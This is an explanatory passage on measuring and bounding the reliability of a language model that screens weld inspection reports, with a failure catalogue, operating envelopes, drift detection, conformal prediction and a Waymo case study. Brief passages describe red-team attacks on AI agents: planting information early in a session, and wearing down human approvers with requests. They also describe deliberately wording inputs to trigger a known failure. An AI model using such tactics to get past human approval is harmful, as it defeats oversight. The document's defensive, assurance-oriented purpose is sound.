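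Both papers examine ways around the limit and find them inadequate. One is to extrapolate from how reliability improves as engineers find and fix faults. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Engineers had first fixed the faults that showed up most often, and those that remained took much longer to appear.

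Another approach is to build several versions of a program and let them vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Inputs that are difficult for one version tend to be difficult for others.

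If the weld company adds a second language model, it would therefore have to test the two together to claim a combined miss rate of 1 in 10,000, and should not get that figure by multiplying two miss rates of 1%. The test would need 29,956 defect reports, each flagged by at least one of the models.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for their requirement falls to 16 days. The weld model resembles such a system, since a computer could run it on a year's reports in much less than a year. But the company is short of correctly labelled reports, which faster computers do not produce. Butler and Finelli also note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

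In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini say that cheap simulation has made much longer tests possible. Doubts about whether the test equipment and scoring are right then matter more than the number of tests. They also reject the fixed limits, such as 1 in 10,000, that others had attributed to them. What a team can show depends on the system, the evidence it can collect and how much testing it can do.

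Because of this limit, test results alone cannot show that a language model is reliable enough to take sole charge of an aircraft's critical controls. Nor can they show that the train processor in Littlewood and Strigini's paper meets its requirement of less than one failure in a trillion hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

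Testing can support the failure rates that many uses require. The main software protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, which 2,995 tests without a failure would support at 95% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery as a proposed use in which even a moderately reliable machine might reduce risk, because human surgeons also fail fairly often. Screening weld reports has an even less demanding target of one miss in 100.

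There is a good argument for measuring a failure rate where possible, even if no standard requires it. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measurement helps show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Standards are unlikely to require a measured failure rate, because not every project could provide one. A team that only follows the standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce the risk.

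### Do the test cases resemble those in use?

Every calculation above assumes that the test cases represent the ones the system will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. In 1993 they knew of no way to predict a program's failure rate in one environment from tests in a different one. The weld model still has this problem.

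Even the company's own archive may be a poor sample. Reports of defects that engineers overlooked at the time are filed among the sound welds, so a test set drawn from the known defects would have too many obvious ones. To get a fairer sample, the company could choose reports at random from the whole archive and have two engineers read each one afresh. If one report in 20 describes a defect, they would have to read about 6,000 to find 299. Where a report leaves out the defect, only a new inspection of the weld would reveal it.

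A gap in the test sample can matter more than the sample's size. If the archive contains no reports dictated by phone, the model could pass 29,956 tests drawn from it, and the company still would not know how often the model misses defects in such reports. The company therefore also needs a way to notice when the reports the model receives in use stop resembling the ones it was tested on.

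## How are known failures catalogued and used as evidence?

The weld company's test statistics show how many defect reports its model misses. Its catalogue of known failures lists which kinds of report the model misses and what the company has done about each.

In the assurance case, the catalogue supports the claim that every known kind of failure has a suitable control. It cannot show that the company has found every kind, although a simple calculation can roughly estimate how many further failures will be of a new kind.

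### One entry in the catalogue

Suppose an inspector writes, "Full penetration not achieved over last 30 mm of weld C14." This means the weld metal has not melted right through the joint, which weakens it. The inspector describes the defect only as the absence of a good result, without naming a crack or other fault. The model clears the report, with "full penetration recorded" as the stated reason.

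| Field | Entry F-07 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The inspector states the defect only by denying a good result |
| Wrong output | "Clear", usually with a justification that leaves out the "not" |
| Consequence | A weak joint goes into service without repair |
| Frequency | The model cleared 6 of 40 such reports in testing; about 20 of the 500 defect reports a year are worded this way |
| Detection | An engineer noticed it while rereading a random sample of cleared reports |
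| Control | Ordinary code sends any report containing a listed phrase, such as "not achieved" or "did not fuse", to an engineer |
| Regression test | The original report, ten rewordings, and ten sound reports that contain "no" or "not" |

The frequency field shows how urgent the problem is. Without the control, a 15% miss rate on 20 reports a year means about three misses, and the target allows five in total. Because the company tested only 40 such reports, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 27%. At that rate the model would miss more than five a year, so this kind of failure alone could exceed the target.

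The control is only partial. A search for "no" or "not" would catch more of these reports, but most sound reports say something like "no cracks found", so engineers would have to read nearly everything. A list of specific phrases avoids this but misses new ones, such as "penetration fell short". The ten sound reports in the regression test guard against the opposite mistake, where a new prompt makes the model flag every sentence containing "not".

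Before writing an entry, an engineer has to check that the suspected trigger is the real one. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) recommends preserving the data and configuration, recreating the failure under controlled conditions, and fixing the random seed if the model's outputs vary. For C14, the engineer could change only "not achieved" to "incomplete". If the model then flags the report every time, the negation is a likely cause. If it still clears the report, the engineer needs to look for a different trigger.

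### Hazard logs, FMEA and ISO 21448

Engineers kept hazard logs long before they used AI. A hazard log is a running list of what could go wrong with a system, who is responsible for each hazard, and whether the controls are in place. Engineers close old entries instead of deleting them, so a reviewer can see how the team dealt with each one.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military set out as a procedure in 1949, is a way to catalogue possible failures before they happen. Engineers list the ways each component can fail (a valve can stick open, stick closed or leak) and work out how each failure would affect the whole system.

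Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores. A failure that scores 10, 2 and 5 gets the same 100 as one that scores 2, 10 and 5, even if the first could kill someone and the second only wastes time. The weld company would do better to record severity, frequency and difficulty of detection in separate fields.

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A camera system may work as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large box. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Testing and experience reveal unknown hazardous scenarios, which the developer can then remove by redesign or by restricting use. Entry F-07 was an unknown hazardous scenario until an engineer reread the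 report on C14.

### Why a learned model has no list of parts to check

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers consider how each component of a system might fail. This step has no good equivalent inside a language model, because an engineer cannot look up the part that processes the word "not", for example. Adelard considers it debatable whether an AI component can contain a "fault", because data shaped its behaviour more than design decisions did. Adelard uses "error" for any behaviour that departs from what the designers intended.

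FMEA still works if the company treats the whole model as one component. The model can pass a defective weld, flag a sound one, return no usable answer, or write a misleading justification, and engineers can work out the consequences of each. But they can't tell from this analysis which reports will cause those failures, which is what a tester most needs to know.

Checking components separately also misses failures that arise between them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can come from interactions among controllers that all work as designed. In the weld system, the report form might cut off the end of long entries to fit a database field. If an inspector mentions the crack only in the last sentence, the model could correctly clear the text it receives, and the engineer could correctly find nothing wrong with the justification.

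Adelard proposes cataloguing failures with a scheme borrowed from medicine. A pathology is an unwanted behaviour, such as hallucination or data drift, that can lead to an error. Its causes lie in the algorithm, data or software, and its symptoms are what an observer could notice in the output or user interface. Different kinds of AI have different pathologies. For example, a classifier may consistently favour a wrong answer because it relies on the wrong features, but it does not invent facts.

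The pathology in F-07 is that the model overlooks negation. The cause might be a shortage of negated sentences in its training data, but the company cannot check this. There may be no symptom, because the justification reads like any other. Adelard acknowledges that some pathologies have no visible symptoms, and that a wrong but plausible output is especially hard to spot.

The scheme lets engineers describe failures in which no part is broken, and it requires them to consider whether anyone would notice. It is less useful for designing tests, because a tester can't work out from a word like "hallucination" which reports to write. Adelard gives only a few examples and recommends research to compile a broad list, along with guidewords for hazard analysis.

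Guidewords are short prompts, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", that a team applies to each flow of information in a system. Chemical engineers have long used them. Applied to the weld reports, "less" suggests a report that has lost its ending, and "reverse" suggests a model that takes a sentence to mean its opposite. A team that tried "reverse" might have found F-07 before the model missed any defects.

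### What public catalogues offer

A company can also borrow from published catalogues. Their compilers found failures in very different ways, which limits how an assessor can use each list.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which covers teams of language-model agents that divide up a task. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the second version of a security-focused list. The AI Incident Database collects reports of actual harm from all kinds of AI systems, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the database's latest additions.

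| Catalogue | How its compilers found failures | Size | Use to an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Reading logs of agent teams at work on test tasks | 14 failure modes; 1,642 labelled logs | Ideas for testing systems with several agents |
| Microsoft's taxonomy | Interviews and analysis, then a year of staged attacks | Seven categories added in 2026 to those of 2025 | Questions about security and human approval |
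| AI Incident Database | Collecting published reports, mostly from the media | Entry numbers up to 1618 by the end of July 2026 | Examples of harm from systems with a similar purpose |

MAST has the most carefully documented method. Six experts read 150 logs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and named the failures they saw without starting from a fixed list. They stopped when further logs showed no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then labelled small batches of logs separately and revised the definitions until they agreed. They reached a final Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the larger collection. Compared with human labels, its kappa was 0.77, and it found 77% of the failures people had marked.

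The most common failures were repeating a step (15.7%), acting against the agent's own reasoning (13.2%) and not recognising that the task was finished (12.4%). The percentages for all 14 modes add up to 100, so each is a share of failures rather than of tasks attempted. Failure rates across the seven systems ranged from 41% to 86.7%, mostly with models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

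An assessor should use MAST's list of failures but ignore the percentages, because *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models fail in characteristically different ways and that model judges can disagree about the cause of the same failure. The list can also help designers. In ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, one agent was ending conversations without the agreement of the agent playing chief executive. When Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, task success rose by 9.4%.

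The list is also specific to systems like MAST's, whose agents shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep their own private information, and describes failures with no MAST counterpart, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability. Three MAST failures, including loss of the conversation history, do not arise in these systems. So when the experts found no new failures in further logs, that was good evidence only about systems like those they had studied.

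According to Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*, the company predicted the failures in the first version of its taxonomy by applying failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to existing and expected agent systems. Its red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, then spent a year testing deployed agents. The tests confirmed some predictions, disproved others and exposed failures that nobody had listed. In one of the new categories, an attacker plants information early in a long session and it biases the agent's later steps, although no single step looks suspicious.

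The red team's most consistently successful method was getting past human approval, partly by wearing reviewers down with requests. This is a warning for the weld company, which relies on engineers to read thousands of justifications a year. The results do not provide a failure rate for ordinary use, because attackers choose their inputs. Microsoft intends the taxonomy as an aid to thinking about threats, not as a compliance checklist. For each category, a developer should ask whether the failure could happen in its own system, under what conditions, and which control would prevent or detect it.

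The AI Incident Database records real harms, but its counts do not measure how common those harms are. It added 148 entries between May and July 2026. A large group of these came from Kosovo because Atherton had searched for older local reports there. Booth (2026) reports that incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, but greater press attention may explain part of that growth. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

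Individual entries can be vague too. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, discusses uncertainty about their causes, their severity and the technical details of the systems involved. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to sort the entries into standard categories, and a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers. Better sorting would make the entries easier to search, but it would not add technical details that journalists did not have.

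An assessor who searches the database by model name will mostly find irrelevant entries, because one model serves many purposes. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a better method, in which a language model writes a short statement of what each system was for and software searches for statements with similar meanings. For the weld model, a useful match might be Google's earthquake alert system, which reportedly underestimated a 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. That system uses quite different technology, but it also had to detect when incoming information called for an alarm. Finding no match is not evidence that a system is safe, because the database mostly contains events that attracted attention.

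### How many kinds of failure are missing?

Suppose the weld company has logged 60 failures in testing and sorted them into 14 types, six of which have occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next failure will be of a new type:

probability of a new type = types seen exactly once / failures logged = 6 / 60 = 10%

This works because a failure that is the only one of its type in the log would have been new if it had come last. Six of the 60 failures fit that description, so if each of the 60 was equally likely to have come last, there was about a 10% chance that the last one would be new. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the method to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, who had worked on it with Alan Turing while breaking codes at Bletchley Park.

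The 10% is a share of failures, not of reports. If the model misses five defect reports a year and the estimate holds in use, a new type of failure will appear about once every two years. But the estimate doesn't measure severity, and the new type could be worse than any of the 14 in the catalogue.

It is also imprecise with so few failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a limit on the error for N logged failures, which at 95% confidence is:

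maximum error = 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(80) / N)

For 60 failures, the error bound is 0.67, so the guarantee only rules out probabilities above 77%. The actual error is probably much smaller, because the bound has to hold in the worst case. But to guarantee an error within five percentage points, the company would need about 10,300 logged failures, which is more than a model good enough to use will ever produce.

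The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides failures into types. If engineers treat every unusual phrase as a separate type, all 60 failures might be one-offs, and the estimate would be 100%. If they group every failure under "misread the text", the estimate would be zero. They should define the types before counting, and an assessor should ask to see the definitions.

Finally, the method assumes that failures keep arising in the same way. Sixty failures from deliberately awkward test reports predict what more reports of that kind would reveal, but inspectors' ordinary reports may reveal different failures. A new prompt, model or group of inspectors also breaks the assumption. The 10% is therefore a good reason to keep looking for failures, but it is too weak to support a numerical claim in the assurance case.

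### Why fixing known failures flatters the score

Suppose the model misses ten of 500 test reports, or 2%. Four of the ten involve negation, and the other six each contain a different unusual phrase. The company adds a general instruction about negation and a list of the six phrases to the prompt. The model now flags all 500. Taken at face value, this result would support a miss rate of at most 0.6%.

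On 500 new reports, the negation instruction may work just as well, but the list of phrases will hardly help, because the inspectors will have used other unusual phrases. If those are as common as before, the model will miss about six reports. That is a real miss rate of 1.2%, which is above the target, although the model missed none in the old test. The company can discover this only by testing on reports that nobody used to make the fix.

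A team can check part of this before the next full test. In a later article, Exponent (2026) recommends testing whether a fix also covers similar cases, and then monitoring for signs that the failure has returned. For F-07, an engineer who has not seen the revised prompt could write 40 new negated sentences to test it. A good result would show that the fix works for negation, but the team would still need the full test to measure the overall miss rate, because the change may have made the model worse at something else.

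Regression tests have a similarly narrow use. They show whether known failures have come back, but a perfect score on them provides little evidence about the failure rate in use.

Even the smallest full test uses about seven months of fresh defect reports, so the company should test its prompt changes in batches. It can add a phrase to the fixed list in F-07 at any time, because this only sends more reports to an engineer and doesn't change the model's answers.

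### The dispute over disclosure

Companies usually know far more about their systems' failures than journalists do, but they rarely share it. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames legal liability. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, points out that a frank account of how a product caused harm helps engineers fix the product, but may also help people who sue the company. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 other lawsuits pending. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports but avoid calling them incidents.

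The other objection is that people can use a list of reliable triggers to make the system fail. Microsoft's red team found that many of its most damaging attacks depended on first extracting details of how a system worked. Even with the weld catalogue, an inspector under pressure to get a weld accepted could read F-07 and word the report to trigger that failure.

Supporters of disclosure reply that when companies hide security problems, only hostile hackers and governments know about them, as Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reports. McGregor argues in the same article that without good public statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for the harm done by the least responsible one.

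The misuse objection is strong for exact triggers but weak for general descriptions. Microsoft publishes its categories without giving attackers a working method for each product. The weld company could likewise disclose publicly that its model sometimes overlooks negation, and show the exact phrases that cause the error only to its assessor.

Liability is harder to deal with. McGregor suggests that a company's lawyers turn its incidents into engineering requirements without adding to its liability. This could make products safer, but an outside assessor would see only the requirements, not the failures behind them. McGregor would also like AI companies to adopt aviation's blameless reporting culture, where people report mistakes because they expect others to learn from the reports rather than punish them.

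Governments have so far required little incident reporting. McGregor notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 make companies report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define kinds of incident and prepare for federal reporting. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because they already have experience sharing information about software vulnerabilities. This is politically realistic, but it would leave out failures like F-07, which involve no attacker.

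The weld company could ask its model supplier for a confidential list of known failures. If the supplier refuses, the company has to look for failures itself, and its assessor should not take the refusal as evidence that there are none.

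## How are the limits of reliable use set and monitored?

The weld company's miss rate applies only to reports like the ones it tested. The company therefore writes down a tested envelope, which is the range of inputs, settings and uses within which it has measured the rate. Reports outside the envelope should go straight to an engineer.

The company needs to document the limits of reliable use and have a way to notice when a report falls outside them. Noticing is the harder part, and it is hardest when a report describes an unfamiliar situation in familiar words.

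### Two precedents

Makers of automated vehicles specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to drive. These may include road types, areas, weather, speeds and times of day. Waymo's driverless taxis are Level 4 on the scale used by the engineering body SAE International. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains that a Level 4 system does all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. If those conditions end during a trip, the car has to reach a safe state by itself.

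The limits can also change while a car is on the road. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let local emergency officials declare temporary no-entry zones. Driverless cars must stay out, and any car already inside must leave.

Toxicologists have a similar idea for models that predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure and can replace some animal tests. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, agreed five principles for judging such models. One requires a defined "applicability domain", the range of chemicals for which the model's predictions are reliable.

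Developers usually work out a model's domain of reliable use from the chemicals they used to build it. Suppose a developer used 300 alcohols and ketones with molecular weights between 50 and 300. A new chemical with a weight of 200 is within that range, but if it contains chlorine, the model has no data on that part of the chemical's structure. The developer can also measure how far the new chemical is from its nearest neighbours in the data.

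| | Operational design domain | Applicability domain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The conditions the designers intend the car to handle | The chemicals behind the model |
| Typical limits | Road type, area, weather, speed | Molecular weight, structural parts, distance from known chemicals |
| Action outside the limits | The car stays out or reaches a safe state | The user treats the prediction as unreliable |
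| Main weakness | Designers may list a condition that they have barely tested | Two very similar chemicals can differ greatly in toxicity |

Each limit on a language model's use should rest on data, as in toxicology, and the system should have a set response when an input crosses that limit, as in driving.

### An envelope for the weld reports

Suppose the model missed two of the 628 randomly chosen defect reports in the company's final test. That result is just enough to support the 1% target at 95% confidence. The envelope might read as follows.

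| Part | Inside the envelope | Evidence | Response outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input type | Typed reports on carbon or stainless steel welds | 2 misses in 628 defect reports; upper bound 1.0% | An engineer reads the full report |
| Language | English | All 628 reports were in English | An engineer reads the full report |
| Length | 5 to 250 words | The test reports covered this range, with no cluster of misses at either end | An engineer reads the full report |
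| User group | The company's own inspectors at four sites | At least 100 test reports from each site | An engineer reads contractors' reports |
| Settings | One model version, prompt and set of sampling settings | The whole test used this configuration | The system stops clearing reports |
| Excluded uses | None | Nobody has tested the model for approving repairs or comparing inspectors | Staff may not use its answers for these purposes |

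The evidence is weaker for each group than for the whole. Suppose 480 of the reports concerned carbon steel and 148 stainless steel, with one miss in each group. The upper bound is 1.0% for carbon steel but 3.2% for stainless. The evidence therefore supports the company's target for the tested mix of steels, but not for stainless steel alone. If the company wins a contract for mostly stainless work, the overall miss rate could exceed 1% even if every report is inside the envelope. The envelope should state the mix as well as the limits.

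The company could instead exclude stainless steel, but if it decides to do so after seeing the results, it should not reuse those results. Dropping whichever group did worst will usually produce a score that overstates the model's performance. The company should choose the groups before the test or run a new test on the smaller envelope.

The settings belong in the envelope because the measurements apply to one fixed model. Adelard mostly confines its analysis to models that stop learning before they go into use. If a model keeps learning, its developer would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. A company that widens its envelope or changes these settings has to decide what to retest.

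### Detecting a report from outside

A few limits need only ordinary code. The software can count words, check the site and read the material field before a report reaches the model. A tester can check the length rule with reports of 4, 5, 250 and 251 words, as with the crack-length program. But these checks can use only what the inspector enters. If the material field defaults to carbon steel and an inspector forgets to change it, a report on an aluminium weld will pass.

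To catch such reports, the company can measure how far each new report is from the reports it used in testing. Software turns the text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. It then computes the distance to, for example, the fifth-nearest tested report. The company computes the same distance for a separate batch of ordinary reports and sets the cut-off so that 95% of them pass.

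Researchers often test such detectors by setting them to accept 95% of familiar inputs and counting how many foreign ones also get through. Liang, Li and Srikant did this in 2018 with an image classifier trained on ten everyday categories, using pictures from a different collection as the foreign inputs. Their own method let through 4.3% of the foreign pictures, compared with 34.7% for an existing method. Detectors can be much less effective when the foreign inputs resemble the familiar ones.

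Even a good detector raises many false alarms when foreign inputs are rare. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 weld reports each year come from outside the envelope. A detector that catches 80% of them would stop 40 and miss ten, but if it also stopped about 500 ordinary reports, only about one alarm in 13 would be genuine. This would be acceptable for the weld company, because an engineer would have only about ten extra reports to read each week. The same false-alarm rate might be intolerable in a car that had to pull over at every alarm.

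The company also needs statistical evidence for the detection rate. By the zero-failure rule, if the detector catches all of 29 randomly chosen foreign reports, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the detector catches at least 90% of such reports. But the company cannot randomly sample the unexpected reports it will receive in future. Staff can write 29 reports about aluminium welds and measure how many the detector catches, but this provides little evidence about how well it would catch kinds of report the company did not think of.

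### New meanings in familiar words

The embeddings of "full penetration achieved" and "full penetration not achieved" are usually close together because the phrases share a subject and nearly all their words, but they require opposite answers from the weld company's model. A harmless remark about a wasps' nest beside the weld may be much further from the tested reports. Distance is therefore a better indicator of unusual subjects and vocabulary than of whether the model will interpret a report correctly.

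A report can also describe something new using only ordinary words. In "Crack at toe of weld B7, third repair at this location", the repeated cracking suggests a deeper cause, such as a badly designed joint. If none of the test reports described a repeated repair, the company has no measured miss rate for such cases.

Arora, Huang and He (2021) compared methods for detecting text that differs from a classifier's training data, using 14 pairs of English datasets. Methods that estimate how ordinary a text looks were better at detecting changes in background, such as style or genre, while methods based on the classifier's confidence were better at detecting changes in meaning. Both generally failed on test examples that other researchers had written to be difficult. The models were much weaker than current ones, so the exact scores are out of date, but the finding is still a good reason to use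 more than one kind of detector.

The company could also ask a second language model whether each report describes anything unfamiliar. This might catch the repeated repair, but the company would have to measure the second model's miss rate too.

### Drift

Drift is a gradual change in the inputs, or in the right answers to them. A company can often detect it in a month of reports even when no single report looks odd. Dong and colleagues recommend continuously estimating the key quantities in a reliability assessment during use, including how often each kind of input occurs.

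The earlier shorthand example shows why the alarm level matters. There, an increase in shorthand from 5% to 20% of defect reports pushed the miss rate above the 1% target. Suppose the share of shorthand among all reports rises in the same way. One common drift measure, the population stability index, compares the old and new share of each group:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

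= 0.15 × ln(0.20 / 0.05) + (−0.15) × ln(0.80 / 0.95) ≈ 0.23

Credit-risk analysts, who have long used the index, often treat only values above 0.25 as a major shift. By that rule, the company would see no major shift even though its model no longer met the target. It would do better to derive the alarm threshold from the miss rate, which reaches 1% when about 14% of defect reports are in shorthand. The alarm should go off well before then, perhaps at 10%.

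Statistics about the reports will not show a change in which answers are correct, so someone has to tell the team when a standard changes. If a new standard lowers the permitted crack length from 3.0 to 2.5 mm, inspectors may write exactly as before, but the model will miss a defect each time it clears a report of a 2.8 mm crack, which used to be the correct answer.

### Abstention and conformal prediction

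A system can also abstain, passing a case to a person instead of answering. In the weld system, an engineer reads the reports it abstains on in full, along with the flagged ones, so the only drawback is the extra reading time. Suppose a version of the model would miss ten of the 500 defect reports a year. If the system abstains on the 800 reports with the least certain predictions, and these include seven of the ten, only three misses remain.

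The company could choose the cut-off for abstention by trial and error, but it would then have no guarantee for new reports. Conformal prediction is a way to choose it from data with a known average error rate. With an error allowance of 5%, the steps are:

1. Set aside 199 labelled reports that played no part in developing the system. These are the calibration cases.
2. Score each one by how badly the model did on it. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
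3. Sort the scores and take the 190th smallest as the threshold, because (199 + 1) × 0.95 = 190.
4. For a new report, score "flag" and "clear" as if each were right, and keep every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.
5. If exactly one answer remains, use it. If both or neither remain, send the report to an engineer.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7. If the model gives "clear" a probability of 0.9 and "flag" 0.1, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, so only "clear" remains. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so both answers remain and an engineer reads the report.

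The guarantee comes from ranking the new report's score, for its right answer, among the 199 others. If the new report comes from the same source as the rest, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the order. It therefore has a 190 / 200, or 95%, chance of taking one of the first 190, in which case the right answer stays in the set. This works even if the probabilities are inaccurate, though poor ones mostly lead to more referrals. The guarantee does not extend outside the envelope, because it requires the new report to come from the same source.

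A 95% guarantee over all reports would be nearly useless to the weld company, because a system that always answered "clear" would meet it. The company should instead calibrate on defect reports alone, with an allowance of 1%. With 199 defect reports, the threshold is the 198th smallest score.

Even then, the guarantee is weaker than the company's target. The 1% is an average over all the sets of 199 reports that the company might have drawn. For the set it actually drew, there is about a 41% chance that the true miss rate is above 1%. If it uses 299 defect reports and takes the highest score as the threshold, that chance falls to just below 5%. The rule that 299 clean tests support a 1% limit uses the same arithmetic.

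The stricter threshold can make the system useless. If the model confidently clears just one of the 299 reports, perhaps because it overlooks a "not", the highest score will be close to 1. "Flag" will then remain a possible answer for almost every new report, so engineers will have to read nearly all of them. The guarantee still holds, but the company would be better off fixing the fault and calibrating again on fresh reports.

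### When the average hides a group

A system can achieve 95% coverage on average and still do badly for a particular group. Suppose its answer sets include the right answer for only 60% of cases in one group, which makes up a tenth of the total, and for 98.9% of the rest:

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 98.9% ≈ 95%

If the group were one inspection site, 40% of its reports would be wrong, compared with 1.1% elsewhere, but the overall error rate would still be exactly as promised.

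The company can calibrate each site separately, which gives each one its own average guarantee. At a 5% allowance this takes at least 19 calibration cases per group, and with only 19 the threshold is the highest score. At a 1% allowance it takes at least 99. The total number of cases needed rises quickly if the company also wants guarantees for each steel, inspector and type of joint. The company also has to name the groups in advance, so separate calibration won't protect a group that nobody has recognised. Without further assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for every individual report.

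### Should anyone rely on a model's own confidence?

Safety engineers often warn against relying on a model's own confidence scores, because the model that makes a mistake also produces the score that should reveal it. For example, a model that overlooks the "not" in "the weld is not sound" may give a high confidence score to the conclusion that the weld is sound.

Evidence on whether a model's confidence is reliable is mixed. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on exam questions before the training that turned it into an assistant, and less so afterwards. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models used as AI agents are better calibrated, but their confidence does not always separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Confidence also tends to become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods of estimating uncertainty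 and found that the estimates got worse for every method as the data moved further from the training data.

The warning is right when confidence scores are the only safeguard, when a report may come from outside the envelope, or when the provider has changed the model since anyone last checked its scores. A company can use the scores to decide which reports an engineer should read if the reports fall inside the envelope, the configuration is fixed, and the company has measured how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones on its own reports.

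Even a well-calibrated model may not meet a strict target. Suppose the weld model clears 9,000 reports with 99% confidence and is right on exactly 99% of them. It is perfectly calibrated, yet it has wrongly cleared 90 defect reports, which is 18% of the 500. To stay within the target's five misses, it would need to be right on about 99.95% of the reports it clears. Checking calibration at that level takes thousands of labelled reports, which the company could use to measure the miss rate directly.

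### Waymo's crash record and freeway ban

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, although the company's figures showed them crashing much less often than human drivers. The ban and the crash figures are compatible because they concern different parts of the operating range and different kinds of failure.

Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The human figure is adjusted upward because roughly 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

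An independent analysis by IIHS found broadly similar results. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, it found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The results for individual cities vary much more.

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All areas studied | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
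| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The columns cover different crashes over different periods, so they don't contradict each other. The IIHS sample for Austin was also small. But San Francisco has the largest reduction of these cities in one column and one of the smallest in the other, so a buyer or regulator should not assume that the overall percentage applies to a particular city or kind of crash.

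The freeway order, which took effect on 11 November, concerned construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and that another appeared to try to bypass a highway patrol traffic break. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited repeated entries into zones where people were working and called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety".

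The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, made corrections and gradually resumed them from late July. In November the company paused freeway rides nationwide again. It said the latest incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and its cars kept running on city streets.

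Nobody could have predicted this from the 82% figure, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. Including freeways would not have helped much, since a car that enters a closure and hits nobody does not add to a count of crashes, even though workers were in danger. Rare injuries also take a very long time to measure. To show that freeway driving causes fewer than one serious injury per 100 million miles, Waymo would need to drive about 300 million freeway miles without one.

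An envelope should therefore list the 82% figure as applying only to "surface streets in these areas". The cities have no appreciable snowfall, so the data don't cover driving in snow. The figure also pools many software versions, and Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether each software release is safe enough, then checks that process against the crash record afterwards. It does not present the 82% as proof that its cars are safe enough.

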